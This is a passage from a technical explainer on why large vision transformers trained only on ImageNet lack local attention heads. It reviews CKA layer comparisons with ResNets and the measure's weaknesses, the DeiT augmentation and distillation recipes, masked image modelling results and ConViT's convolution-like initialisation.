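A different experiment by Raghu and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They trained L/16 and B/32 on subsets of JFT-300M and compared each layer with the corresponding layer of a model trained on the full set. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers represent the same images, from 0 to 1. With 3 percent of the data, or about 9 million images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on the full set. Higher layers needed much more data to become as similar,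 especially in L/16.

The similarity of the lowest layers after 9 million images suggests that their local heads don't require hundreds of millions. L/16 may acquire these heads between 1.3 and 9 million images, at least with JFT labels and the JFT recipe. The accuracies are consistent with a fairly low threshold, because L/16 made most of its improvement between ImageNet-1k and the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k.

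However, CKA does not measure attention distance. Two layers with different heads can arrange images in similar ways, particularly since the residual connection carries each layer's input forward. This matters less in the lowest layers than in later ones. Raghu and colleagues found that the attention and small-network steps contributed strongly to the patch vectors in the first half of a B/16 model. A large change in the early heads would therefore probably affect the layer's output, though perhaps only slightly.

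The subset experiment also weakens the link between early locality and accuracy. In the 2020 study, L/16 did much worse than a large ResNet when both were trained on 9 million JFT images. But with about that much data, the lower layers of L/16 already resembled those of the fully trained model, while the higher layers did not. Its poor accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the later layers. The ImageNet-only L/16 may also have a problem in its early layers, but a shortage of data can evidently hurt a ViT's accuracy without causing one.

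### Masking out distant patches

The comparisons so far relate head distances to accuracy without changing the heads. Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead took trained models and blocked attention between patches more than a chosen distance apart, varying that distance to test how much a model relies on long-range attention. They published the results as curves, without numerical losses for the individual distances or pretraining sets.

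In their results, the large model trained only on ImageNet did not follow the other models' pattern. This test does not depend on average attention distances, and it gives further evidence that the model uses distance unusually. The result does not show that the missing local heads made the model less accurate.

Masking attention to distant patches damages global heads but spares local ones, so its effect on accuracy reflects how much the model depends on its global heads. Suppose a mask on a 14 by 14 grid allows each patch to attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours. A head that already attends only within this 3 by 3 block loses nothing, while a head that attends equally to all patches loses 96 percent of its attention on average. Widening the permitted area to 7 by 7 patches still removes about 81 percent of the uniform head's attention (again the writer's arithmetic).

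Raghu and colleagues' suggestion is about local heads, so testing it in a trained model would require the opposite mask. One could block attention to nearby patches in only the two lowest layers of the JFT version of L/16 and see whether its accuracy falls toward that of the ImageNet version. A large fall would still be hard to interpret, because the later layers learned to work with the output of intact early layers. A model trained from the start without local heads could have found another way to process the same information.

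For the same reason, masking the ImageNet-only L/16 so that it attends locally cannot show how accurate it would have been if it had developed local heads. The mask restricts where its heads can attend, but their queries, keys and values are still those of a model that learned to attend globally. Testing whether local heads would have raised its accuracy would require giving the model a local preference before or during training and letting the rest of the network adapt.

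## Comparing early ViT layers with convolutional networks

If local heads function like early convolutions, a ViT that has them should process images much as a convolutional network does in its first layers. Attention distance cannot test this because it measures where a head gets its information, not what the head computes from it. Raghu and colleagues therefore also compared the outputs of ViT and ResNet layers directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the same score they applied to the models trained on subsets of JFT-300M.

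### How the score works

Neurons in separately trained networks have no natural pairing, and one layer may have far more of them than another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got round this by comparing relations between images. Two layers count as similar if the images that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. The calculation has four steps:

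1. Pass the same *m* images through both networks and record the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons in the chosen layers. This gives a matrix *X* for one layer and *Y* for the other, with one row per image and one column per neuron.
2. Centre each column by subtracting its average over the images.
3. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both have *m* rows and *m* columns, however many neurons the layers have. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the outputs for images *i* and *j*.
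4. Multiply the matching entries of *K* and *L*, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Take three images and two layers with one neuron each. The neuron in layer A outputs 1, 2 and 3 for the three images, and the neuron in layer B outputs 0, 0 and 3. Centring turns these into −1, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 2, and the Gram matrices are

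$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the sizes of the matrices are 2 and 6, so the score is 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75. Both layers separate the third image from the first, but only layer A separates the first from the second.

If layer B had a second neuron that copied the first, every entry of *L* would double and the score would stay at 0.75. Renumbering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the space of activations, or multiplying all activations in a layer by the same positive number also leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some neurons more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change could not distinguish between any two layers with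 at least as many neurons as images.

If the comparison includes the outputs of all patches, renumbering can also move features between positions, so shuffling the patches in the same way for every image leaves the CKA score unchanged. CKA therefore does not measure locality, and any link to local attention has to come from which heads are compared.

To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and at most 15.1 percent for measures based on canonical correlation, an older statistical method. In transformers,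 however, the alternatives also passed the test, so the case for preferring CKA there is weaker.

Raghu and colleagues used 10,240 images, split into batches of 1,024, and averaged the results of 20 repetitions. Using as few as 2,560 images made no noticeable difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) later found the linear form of CKA stable at 10,000 images, so the sample was large enough. The batch method comes from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) and leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrices to correct a bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the uncorrected score approaches 1 when features outnumber images, even for random, unrelated data. The correction matters for ViTs because L/16 has 1,024 features for each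 of its 196 patches.

### ViT layers and ResNet layers

Raghu and colleagues compared every layer of ViTs and ResNets, both pretrained on JFT-300M. The lower half of ResNet-50 (about 60 layers) resembled roughly the lowest quarter of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The highest ViT layers resembled no part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly process the class token, which a ResNet does not have.

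The figure of 60 layers is higher than the 50 in ResNet-50's name because the team also recorded intermediate steps such as normalisation. This gives about 120 recorded layers for ResNet-50 and more than 140 for L/16. The team concluded that a ResNet needs many more layers to reach a similar representation. But the difference is small when counted in blocks, since half of ResNet-50 is eight of its 16 residual blocks and a quarter of L/16 is six of its 24 transformer layers. The correspondence between the lower parts of the two networks holds however the layers are counted, and it is the more useful result here.

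Layers within a ViT resembled one another much more than layers within a ResNet did. The ResNets had distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers. Raghu and colleagues traced the ViTs' greater uniformity to their residual (skip) connections by training ViTs with these connections removed from one block. Layers before that block then had very little similarity to layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 percent.

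These comparisons used ViTs with local heads. If those heads make the lower layers resemble a ResNet, the resemblance should be weaker in an L/16 trained only on ImageNet, because that model lacks local heads. Raghu and colleagues did not publish that comparison, but they did separate the local heads from the global ones within a single layer.

### Local and global heads in the first layer

They ordered the heads in the first layer of L/16 and H/14 by mean attention distance and formed subsets, from the most local heads to the most global. They then calculated CKA between the output of each subset and five early units of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance rose, both for L/16 and H/14 against ResNet-50 and for L/16 against the deeper ResNet-152. For L/16 against ResNet-50, CKA fell from about 0.6 to about 0.25 as mean distance rose from roughly 40 to 100 pixels.

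A head's attention distance is therefore related to the kind of feature it produces. This is better evidence for a link between local heads and convolution than the finding that hybrid models have weaker local attention, because it concerns what the heads output, not just where they attend.

Raghu and colleagues call the test interventional, but it only selects which outputs to compare and does not change the model, so it does not show that the ViT needs its local heads. A score of 0.6 also does not mean that the local heads compute convolutions. The most local subset in L/16 has a mean attention distance of about 40 pixels, more than twice the 17 pixels for a head that attends evenly to the surrounding 3 by 3 block of patches.

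Part of the trend also has a simpler explanation. A head that attends only to its own patch passes on a linear transformation of that patch, and the output of an early ResNet layer also stays close to the pixels. Images that look alike will then have similar outputs in both networks, whatever either has learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that resemblance among the input images can produce high CKA scores even between random networks that behave quite differently. A global head averages over many patches and loses more of the input, which could lower its score for the same reason. If similarity still fell with distance when the test was repeated with an untrained ResNet, the trend would not require learned convolutional features.

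The size of the subsets could also matter. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the usual estimate of CKA is biased when it is computed from only a sample of the neurons. If all the subsets have the same number of heads, the bias should affect them about equally and leave the downward trend intact, but Raghu and colleagues do not report how many heads each subset has.

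### Effective receptive fields

A head's output is only part of what a layer passes on. Raghu and colleagues measured the effective receptive field of complete layers, meaning how strongly the central position responds to each part of the image. They took the absolute value of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in a pixel alters the output, and averaged it over all channels and 32 random images.

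In ResNet-50, the receptive field started small and grew gradually. In ViT-B/32, it was larger from the first layers and became much more global around the middle of the network. The ViT's strong dependence on the central patch came largely from the residual addition, most clearly in later layers. In ResNet-50, the receptive fields looked similar before and after the addition.

A ViT thus has two sources of local information. The residual connection carries only the patch's own content, and local heads can add information from the patches next to it. Without local heads in its lowest layers, an L/16 would still have each patch's own content and a broad mixture of the whole image, but little that is specific to the immediate surroundings, where edges and textures continue from one patch into the next. Its receptive field should then show a strong centre against a fairly even background. This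 remains a prediction, because Raghu and colleagues published no receptive fields for the ImageNet-only model.

### Criticism of the score

CKA reduces two large sets of activations to one number, and that number can mislead in both directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, began with two identical copies of a layer's activations and moved one group of images in one copy by a distance *c*, all in the same direction. They proved that as *c* grows, the score between the copies approaches

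$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

Here ρ is the share of images in the smaller of the two groups, moved or unmoved, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation vector of that group. The denominator of the middle term is the average squared length of the activation vectors over all images, and *d* is the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy. If the smaller group is a single image out of 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001. One outlier that is far enough away can therefore bring the score of two otherwise identical layers close to zero.

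Davari and colleagues found the same in a trained network. They took a convolutional network's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and shifted one whole class without moving it across the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 percent accuracy. They also retrained a network to produce whatever pattern of layer similarities they wanted, such as highly similar first and last layers or a Christmas tree in the similarity map, while accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original 85.9 percent.

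Later work identifies other reasons a CKA score can be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a score near zero if they duplicate or scale their features unequally. The low CKA score between the highest ViT layers and a ResNet is therefore weak evidence that they perform different functions.

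High similarity scores can be just as misleading, and this matters more for early layers. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored relatively high in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. But Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the network and the images.

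None of this overturns the ViT–ResNet comparison. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA, and that some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications. A single outlier is also unlikely to explain a steady decline across several subsets of heads, five ResNet units and three pairs of models. The absolute scores are less reliable than the trend. Raghu and colleagues report no error bars, and for some pretrained models they had only one training run.

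A single similarity score can hide finer differences, and Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. One candidate is the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that one study found this distance generally tracked changes in a network's behaviour better than CKA did. Applying it to the subsets of heads would be a useful check.

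### Similar early layers from 3 percent of JFT-300M

The CKA results also appear contradictory. L/16 did not form local heads in its lowest layers from ImageNet alone, yet a small part of JFT-300M was enough to make its lower layers resemble those of the fully trained model. Raghu and colleagues give the size of that part as 3 percent in the text of their paper but 10 percent in the plot's caption.

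Even 3 percent of JFT-300M, about 9 million images, is seven times the size of ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million, and 10 percent is about 23 times the size. The local heads could therefore be missing at 1.3 million images and present at 9 million without contradiction.

Alternatively, the heads may still differ at 9 million images, with the residual connection hiding the difference from the score. A small calculation gives an idea of how much it could hide. Suppose the layer's input is the same in two models, but what the heads add to it is entirely different. If the added vectors are half as long as the input vectors, their Gram matrix is a quarter of the size, and the score is

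$$\frac{1}{1 + (1/4)^2} \approx 0.94$$

This assumes that the additions occupy separate directions from the input and from each other, and spread over a similar number of dimensions. Two layers whose attention has nothing in common would then look almost identical. If the additions were as long as the input, the score would fall to 0.5. The residual connection probably hides less of the difference between the lowest layers, which change the patch vectors more than later layers do.

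Networks without attention heads also tend to learn similar early-layer representations across datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found this for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Much of the similarity between ViTs trained on different amounts of JFT-300M may therefore reflect simple visual features that any reasonable image model learns. These features need not depend on a particular mix of local and global heads.

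It seems more likely that L/16 formed at least some local heads in its early layers when trained on 9 million images, 3 percent of the dataset, than that the similarity score failed to reflect a large change. Measuring this model's attention distances would settle the question, but Raghu and colleagues reported only its similarity scores.

### What the layers can classify

Similarity to a well-trained model is also different from usefulness, which Raghu and colleagues tested more directly by fitting linear classifiers, known as linear probes, to frozen layers. They fitted each probe by regularised least squares, which has an exact solution, so differences between probes don't come from how well each one trained.

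The gap of about 30 points between JFT-300M and ImageNet pretraining in the middle layers does not depend on CKA and is unlikely to be a measurement artifact. The larger dataset also led to better probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the advantage is not specific to the ImageNet classes.

The gap is less informative about the local heads, partly because these probes combine the outputs of all patches before classifying, which discards the positions of features. Probes on the 3 percent models would be more informative. If those models' early layers were as useful as the full model's, the high similarity scores would be easier to trust.

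### A ViT and a ResNet on small datasets

Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, attempted the comparison with ResNets for ViTs that had little data. They trained a six-layer ViT with 9.6 million parameters and a ResNet-18 with 11.5 million from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each model trained for 500 passes over the data. The accuracies, in percent, were:

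| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.36 | 54.31 | 95.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.8 | 70.7 | 95.78 |

Zhu and colleagues then made CKA maps comparing the ViT's layers with the ResNet's, and compared these with the map that Raghu and colleagues published for models trained on JFT-300M. The correspondence between lower ViT layers and lower ResNet layers disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but much of it remained on SVHN, where the ViT was nearly as accurate as the ResNet. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ViT could learn local relations from SVHN's simple digit images but not from the more complicated CIFAR images, and that this explains the accuracies.

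This pattern is what one would expect if early locality mattered, but the evidence is weak. The comparison with JFT-300M changes model size, image resolution and image content along with the amount of data. Zhu and colleagues also list SVHN at 600,000 images, against 50,000 training images for each CIFAR set, so the better result on SVHN may come from more data rather than simpler pictures.

Their attention maps don't settle the question either. The team averaged the weights of all the heads in a layer and overlaid the result on the image as a single mask. This mask shows which regions receive attention, but not how far they are from the patches attending to them. In the CIFAR-10 model, the first layer already concentrated on a small area, usually one with high contrast. If many distant patches attend to that area, the mask looks local even though the heads are not. Plotting the mean attention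 distance for each head would have tested the explanation directly.

Zhu and colleagues also gave both networks the same learning rate and optimiser, with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. They did this to be fair, but identical settings can favour the architecture they suit better. Part of the ViT's deficit on CIFAR may therefore come from the training recipe, and a recipe designed for ViTs might reduce it without more images.

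## ImageNet-only training with strong augmentation: DeiT and later models

Within months of the original ViT study, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) reported in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the same architecture could do well without a large pretraining set. They trained B/16 on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, and it reached 83.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning at 384 by 384 pixels. The original B/16, trained on the same images and fine-tuned at the same resolution, had reached 77.9 percent, and the original L/16 had reached 76.5 percent.

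The DeiT models ("data-efficient image transformers") come in three sizes, all smaller than L/16. Tiny has 5 million parameters and 3 heads per layer, Small has 22 million parameters and 6 heads per layer, and Base has practically the same architecture as the original B/16.

The extra 5.2 points of the Base model, DeiT-B, must therefore come from the training recipe. A different recipe might also have given L/16 and H/14 the local heads they lacked in 2021.

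### The recipe

Augmentation alters the training images at random, so the network rarely receives the same input twice. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle. DeiT also uses repeated augmentation, which trains on three differently altered copies of each image. An epoch of the usual length therefore covers only a third of the images, three times each.

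The last two parts of the recipe are regularisers. Stochastic depth skips layers at random during training, and label smoothing moves a tenth of each label's weight from the true class to the others. The table compares the main settings with those that Touvron and colleagues list for the original ViT-B on ImageNet. The numbers of updates are calculated from the batch sizes.

| Setting | Original ViT-B | DeiT-B |
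|---|---|---|
| Nominal passes over ImageNet-1k | 300 | 300 |
| Images per batch | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Updates to the weights | about 95,000 | about 380,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none |
| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 |
| RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, repeated augmentation | none | all five |

Strong weight decay could hold heads near uniform attention. Both recipes use the usual form of the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights at each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the peak learning rate, that fraction is 0.0009 for the original recipe and 0.00005 for DeiT, a factor of 18. DeiT makes four times as many updates, so the difference over the whole run is a factor of about 4.5. Touvron and colleagues found that the original weight decay hurt convergence in their setting.

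Touvron et al. also retrained DeiT-B, which scores 81.8 percent at 224 by 224 pixels before fine-tuning, with one or two training settings changed at a time. Five variants with less or different image augmentation scored between 75.8 and 81.2 percent. Leaving out repeated augmentation lowered the score to 76.5, and replacing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent lowered it to 74.5, so the optimiser mattered about as much as any of the augmentation. Adding dropout lowered the score by half a point, but the difference disappeared after fine-tuning.

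Removing either random erasing or stochastic depth cut accuracy to around 4 percent. These two results probably overstate how much each technique helps, because Touvron and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and suspect that those settings no longer suited the changed training procedure.

All these ablations measure accuracy and don't show which ingredients, if any, affect how far the heads attend. Santiago Toledo and Martínez later tested whether CutMix does.

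### A convolutional teacher

Touvron and colleagues also trained versions of DeiT by distillation, in which a network learns partly from the predictions of another, the teacher. Their best teacher was a RegNetY, a convolutional network with 84 million parameters and 82.9 percent accuracy, which they had trained on the same images. The loss gives equal weight to the true label $y$ and to the teacher's top choice $y_t$:

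$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y_t)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of the student's predicted probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. In the full method, the student has a distillation token, a second extra vector alongside the class token. The distillation token learns to predict the teacher's choice while the class token learns to predict the true label, and the final prediction combines the two.

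At 224 by 224 pixels, training on the teacher's predicted labels raised DeiT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 81.8 to 83.0 percent, and adding the distillation token raised it to 83.4. Training for 1,000 epochs and then fine-tuning at a higher resolution brought accuracy to 85.2 percent, one point above the original ViT-B/16 pretrained on JFT-300M.

The teacher's architecture seems to matter more than its accuracy. A small RegNetY with 80.0 percent accuracy produced a student with 82.7 percent, while a DeiT-B teacher with 81.8 percent produced one with 81.9 percent. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the convolutional network's inductive bias, though they consider this difficult to establish formally. The student agreed with its teacher more often than an undistilled DeiT did, but training a student to imitate any teacher would have that effect.

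d'Ascoli and colleagues compared attention distances in DeiT-S trained with and without a RegNetY teacher. At the end of training, the distilled model had shorter distances and was 1.1 points more accurate. The greater locality may not explain the higher accuracy, since the teacher also corrects labels. For example, when a random crop cuts the cat out of a picture labelled "cat", the teacher can supply a label that fits what remains.

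Distilled models are poor evidence of how much data a ViT needs to learn to attend locally, because they learn partly from the outputs of a network with built-in locality. The undistilled DeiT is better evidence.

### How much data augmentation can replace

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, measured how far augmentation can substitute for data. They trained ViTs from Tiny to Large on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, with 28 combinations of augmentation, regularisation and weight decay. With the best combinations, models trained on ImageNet-1k were about as accurate as the same models trained on the ten times larger ImageNet-21k without augmentation or regularisation. Models trained for longer on ImageNet-21k, with augmentation and regularisation, matched or beat the original ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M.

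Strong augmentation reduces the number of images needed but not the computation, which Steiner and colleagues found to be roughly the same either way. The reduction also applies mainly to accuracy on ImageNet. When they transferred the models to 19 other tasks, 30 passes over ImageNet-21k gave clearly better results than 300 passes over ImageNet-1k, with equal computation. Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can thus have learned different features, so augmentation that improves accuracy as much as ten times the data may not have the same effect as that data on local heads.

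Augmentation also makes up for less of the missing data as the dataset shrinks. On a set of about 3,000 pet photographs, Steiner and colleagues could not get a ViT trained from scratch close to the accuracy of a pretrained one, however long they trained it. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained DeiT-S on random fractions of ImageNet-1k, increasing the number of passes to keep the total number of image presentations constant. Accuracy fell from 79.9 percent with all the images to 74.6 with half, 66.1 with three tenths and 48.0 with one tenth. Because only the number of distinct images changed, attention distances for these models would be very useful for isolating the effect of dataset size on local attention, but the published distances are for the full dataset.

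Vision transformers do better on some small datasets. DeiT-B reached 97.5 percent accuracy when trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, against 81.4 percent for the small ViT of Zhu and colleagues. Touvron and colleagues used a model nine times as large, enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained for up to 7,200 epochs. Evidently, 50,000 images can be enough for much higher accuracy than the smaller ViT reached.

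### DeiT's attention during training

d'Ascoli and colleagues measured attention distances throughout training, which Raghu and colleagues had not done for the large ImageNet-only models. They followed DeiT-S for 300 passes and averaged the distances of all the heads in each layer. During the first few passes the average fell in all 12 layers. It then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones. Tiny and Base models behaved similarly.

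Every image is new to a model during its first pass over a dataset, so at that stage training on 1.3 million images is much like training on a larger collection of the same kind. If attention becomes local within a few passes, a shortage of images is unlikely to prevent it from becoming local. A small dataset could still undo the locality later, after the model has seen the same images many times, but this did not happen in the lower layers of DeiT-S.

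Too few updates also seems a less likely explanation for the lack of local heads in the ImageNet-only L/16. DeiT makes about 1,250 updates per nominal pass through the data, so its attention became local within several thousand updates, while L/16 received about 95,000. However, L/16 has 14 times as many parameters as DeiT-S and might need more updates.

It is less certain how convolutional the early layers became. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the attention maps of DeiT's first layer over 100 images. The maps looked random before training. After training, most heads attended mainly to the query patch itself and gave the rest of their weight to the patches immediately around it. Part of the measured fall therefore comes from attention to the patch itself rather than from a move toward convolution.

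The larger DeiT-B was also less local than DeiT-Ti, with clearly longer average attention distances in its first layers after training. If this trend with size extended to L/16, it would fit the missing local heads. But a layer's average is a poor guide to whether local heads are missing, because it rises both when a layer loses local heads and when it adds global ones. DeiT-Ti has only three heads per layer, whereas DeiT-B has twelve and can add global heads while keeping its local ones.

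### Individual heads and their pretraining sets

Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, plotted each attention head of a supervised DeiT-Base. Attention was local in the lower layers and more global in the higher ones, which they say closely matches the original ViT study. Some heads in the lower layers also had low entropy, meaning they concentrated on few patches. The standard DeiT recipe uses only ImageNet-1k, so these heads presumably formed from its 1.3 million labelled images. A model trained with MoCo v3, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered versions of the same image, had a very similar pattern.

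The supervised models of Walmer and colleagues were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and only fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, so they can't show what 1.3 million images are enough for. They do provide evidence about the range between 1.3 million and 300 million images, which the 2021 measurements left open. The wider collection of 20 models included a supervised L/16, and all 20 had offset local heads, which attend to a spot just beside the query. In supervised models, these heads typically occurred only in the first three to six layers. L/16 can therefore form early local heads from 14 million images, at least with the strong augmentation these models received.

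Masked image modelling changes which layers attend locally, even with the same training images. The network receives a picture with some patches hidden and learns to predict the missing content. In SimMIM, a version that predicts pixel colours, Xie and colleagues found a mixture of local and global heads in every layer, and the average attention distance fell slightly with depth. When they varied the masking in Swin, a related architecture, attention distances were short and fine-tuned accuracy was high if the hidden pixels lay on average 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one, though the task's moderate difficulty might have caused each separately. The most telling cases are two models that Walmer and colleagues examined, an L/16 and an H/14 trained on ImageNet-1k with another such method, masked autoencoding (MAE). Both had offset local heads, although supervised models of the same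 sizes trained on the same images lacked local heads in their lowest layers.

### The missing heads of L/16

The table sets these measurements beside those of Raghu and colleagues, who examined the models with the original recipe.

| Model | Pretraining images | Training | Early local heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | ImageNet-1k | labels, original recipe | yes |
| L/16 and H/14 | ImageNet-1k | labels, original recipe | none in the two lowest layers |
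| DeiT-B, a B/16 | ImageNet-1k | labels, DeiT recipe | yes |
| L/16 | ImageNet-21k | labels, strong augmentation | yes |
| L/16 and H/14 | ImageNet-1k | MAE, no labels | yes |
| L/16 and H/14 | JFT-300M | labels, original recipe | yes |

The MAE models indicate that 1.3 million images contain enough information for a large ViT to learn local attention if the training objective makes use of it. The 2021 result still supports a narrower claim, that this many images are too few when the model is trained on class labels with the original recipe. Predicting hidden patches may encourage a network to use the surrounding patches more than predicting a single label per image does.

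DeiT-B has the same 16-pixel patches as L/16 and forms local heads when trained on the same number of images, so small patches do not in themselves prevent local heads. But DeiT-B differs from L/16 in both size and training recipe, and either could explain the local heads. Measuring the heads of an L/16 trained on ImageNet-1k labels with strong augmentation would show whether the recipe is enough. This may not require new training, because Steiner and colleagues trained Large models on ImageNet-1k and released more than 50,000 models from their study.

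Even if that L/16 did have local heads, the result would not show that augmentation was the cause, because the DeiT recipe also has much weaker weight decay and four times as many updates. Strong augmentation also doesn't guarantee that a bigger model will perform well. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained a DeiT with the width and 16 heads per layer of a Large model but only 12 layers, and it scored 77.5 percent, compared with 81.8 for DeiT-B. It fell behind even a smaller DeiT trained in the same way, which they attribute to the reductions in batch size and learning rate they made to fit the model on their hardware.

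### Accuracy with less built-in locality

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, removed the built-in grouping of neighbouring pixels by making every pixel its own patch, with learned position embeddings. On ImageNet-1k at much reduced resolution, the Large model scored 76.9 percent with single-pixel patches and 75.6 percent with 2×2-pixel patches. The single-pixel Base model scored 76.1 percent, so here a large ViT did not fall behind a smaller one when trained on 1.3 million images. Single-pixel patches also improved accuracy on the small CIFAR-100 dataset. The comparison favours single-pixel patches in one respect, because having four times as many patches requires far more computation per image. The network can do without built-in grouping, but it may still rely on local attention that it has learned.

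Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues bears more directly on whether accuracy depends on local heads. They trained B/16 on ImageNet-1k with and without position embeddings. Without them, the model ignores the order of the patches, so it can't have offset heads, such as one that attends to the patch left of the query, and no head can tell a near patch from a far one with the same content. A head can still attend to the query's own patch or to similar-looking patches that happen to be nearby. Accuracy was 81.2 percent without position embeddings and 82.8 percent with learned ones.

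Those 1.6 points include any contribution from the picture's overall layout, so local attention by position may account for even less. By comparison, the original L/16 scored 10.6 points lower after pretraining on ImageNet-1k than after pretraining on JFT-300M. A Large model might depend more on local heads than a Base model does, especially with a weaker training recipe, but the lack of local heads would explain most of that gap only if the Large model depended on them several times as much.

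Removing position information after training has a much larger effect. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the position embeddings from a trained DeiT-Ti, its accuracy fell from 72.2 to 38.3 percent. The two models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that disabling local heads after training could also exaggerate their importance.

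## Starting from convolution-like heads: ConViT

DeiT starts training with no preference for nearby patches, and its lower layers learn to attend locally. d'Ascoli and colleagues instead initialized most of ConViT's attention heads to imitate a convolution, but training can move them away from this starting point. If a ViT performs badly when trained on few images because it first has to learn locality, ConViT's advantage over DeiT should be largest on small datasets.

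### Content and position in the score

Write $x_i$ for the content of patch *i* and $p_i$ for its position embedding, and let *M* stand for the product of the query and key matrices, including the division by $\sqrt{D_h}$. Leaving out normalisation, the first-layer score that goes into the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = x_i M x_j^\top + x_i M p_j^\top + p_i M x_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

The term $x_i M x_j^\top$ compares the contents of two patches, so it changes with the image. The term $x_i M p_j^\top$ combines the query's content with the key's position, and could make every blue patch attend to the top row, wherever the blue patch is. The term $p_i M x_j^\top$ combines the query's position with the key's content, and could make each position attend to a particular kind of content. Only $p_i M p_j^\top$ depends on the two positions alone, so it is the same for every image. A head is local on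 every image only if this term favours neighbouring patches enough to outweigh the other three.

Suppose a head must give 90 percent of its attention to the 3 by 3 block around the query, with one score for all nine patches in the block and a lower score for all the others. On a 14 by 14 grid, 187 patches lie outside the block, and the two scores must differ by ln 187, or about 5.2. On the 7 by 7 grid of a model with 32-pixel patches, only 40 lie outside it, and the scores must differ by ln 40, or about 3.7 (the writer's arithmetic). The somewhat smaller difference on the coarser grid adds a little to the case that B/32's larger patches helped it form local heads.

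With added position embeddings, training also has to arrange 196 vectors so that $p_i M p_j^\top$ is roughly the same for every pair of patches with the same offset. Relative position encodings remove this task by adding a term $v \cdot r_\delta$ to the score, where $\delta$ is the offset from query to key, $r_\delta$ describes that offset, and $v$ is a vector specific to the head. Whatever the head learns about "one patch to the right" then applies everywhere in the image.

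### Nine heads and a 3 by 3 kernel

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, used this term to build a convolution out of attention heads. They set the ordinary query and key matrices to zero, which removes content from the score, and make the rest fall with the squared distance from a chosen offset Δ:

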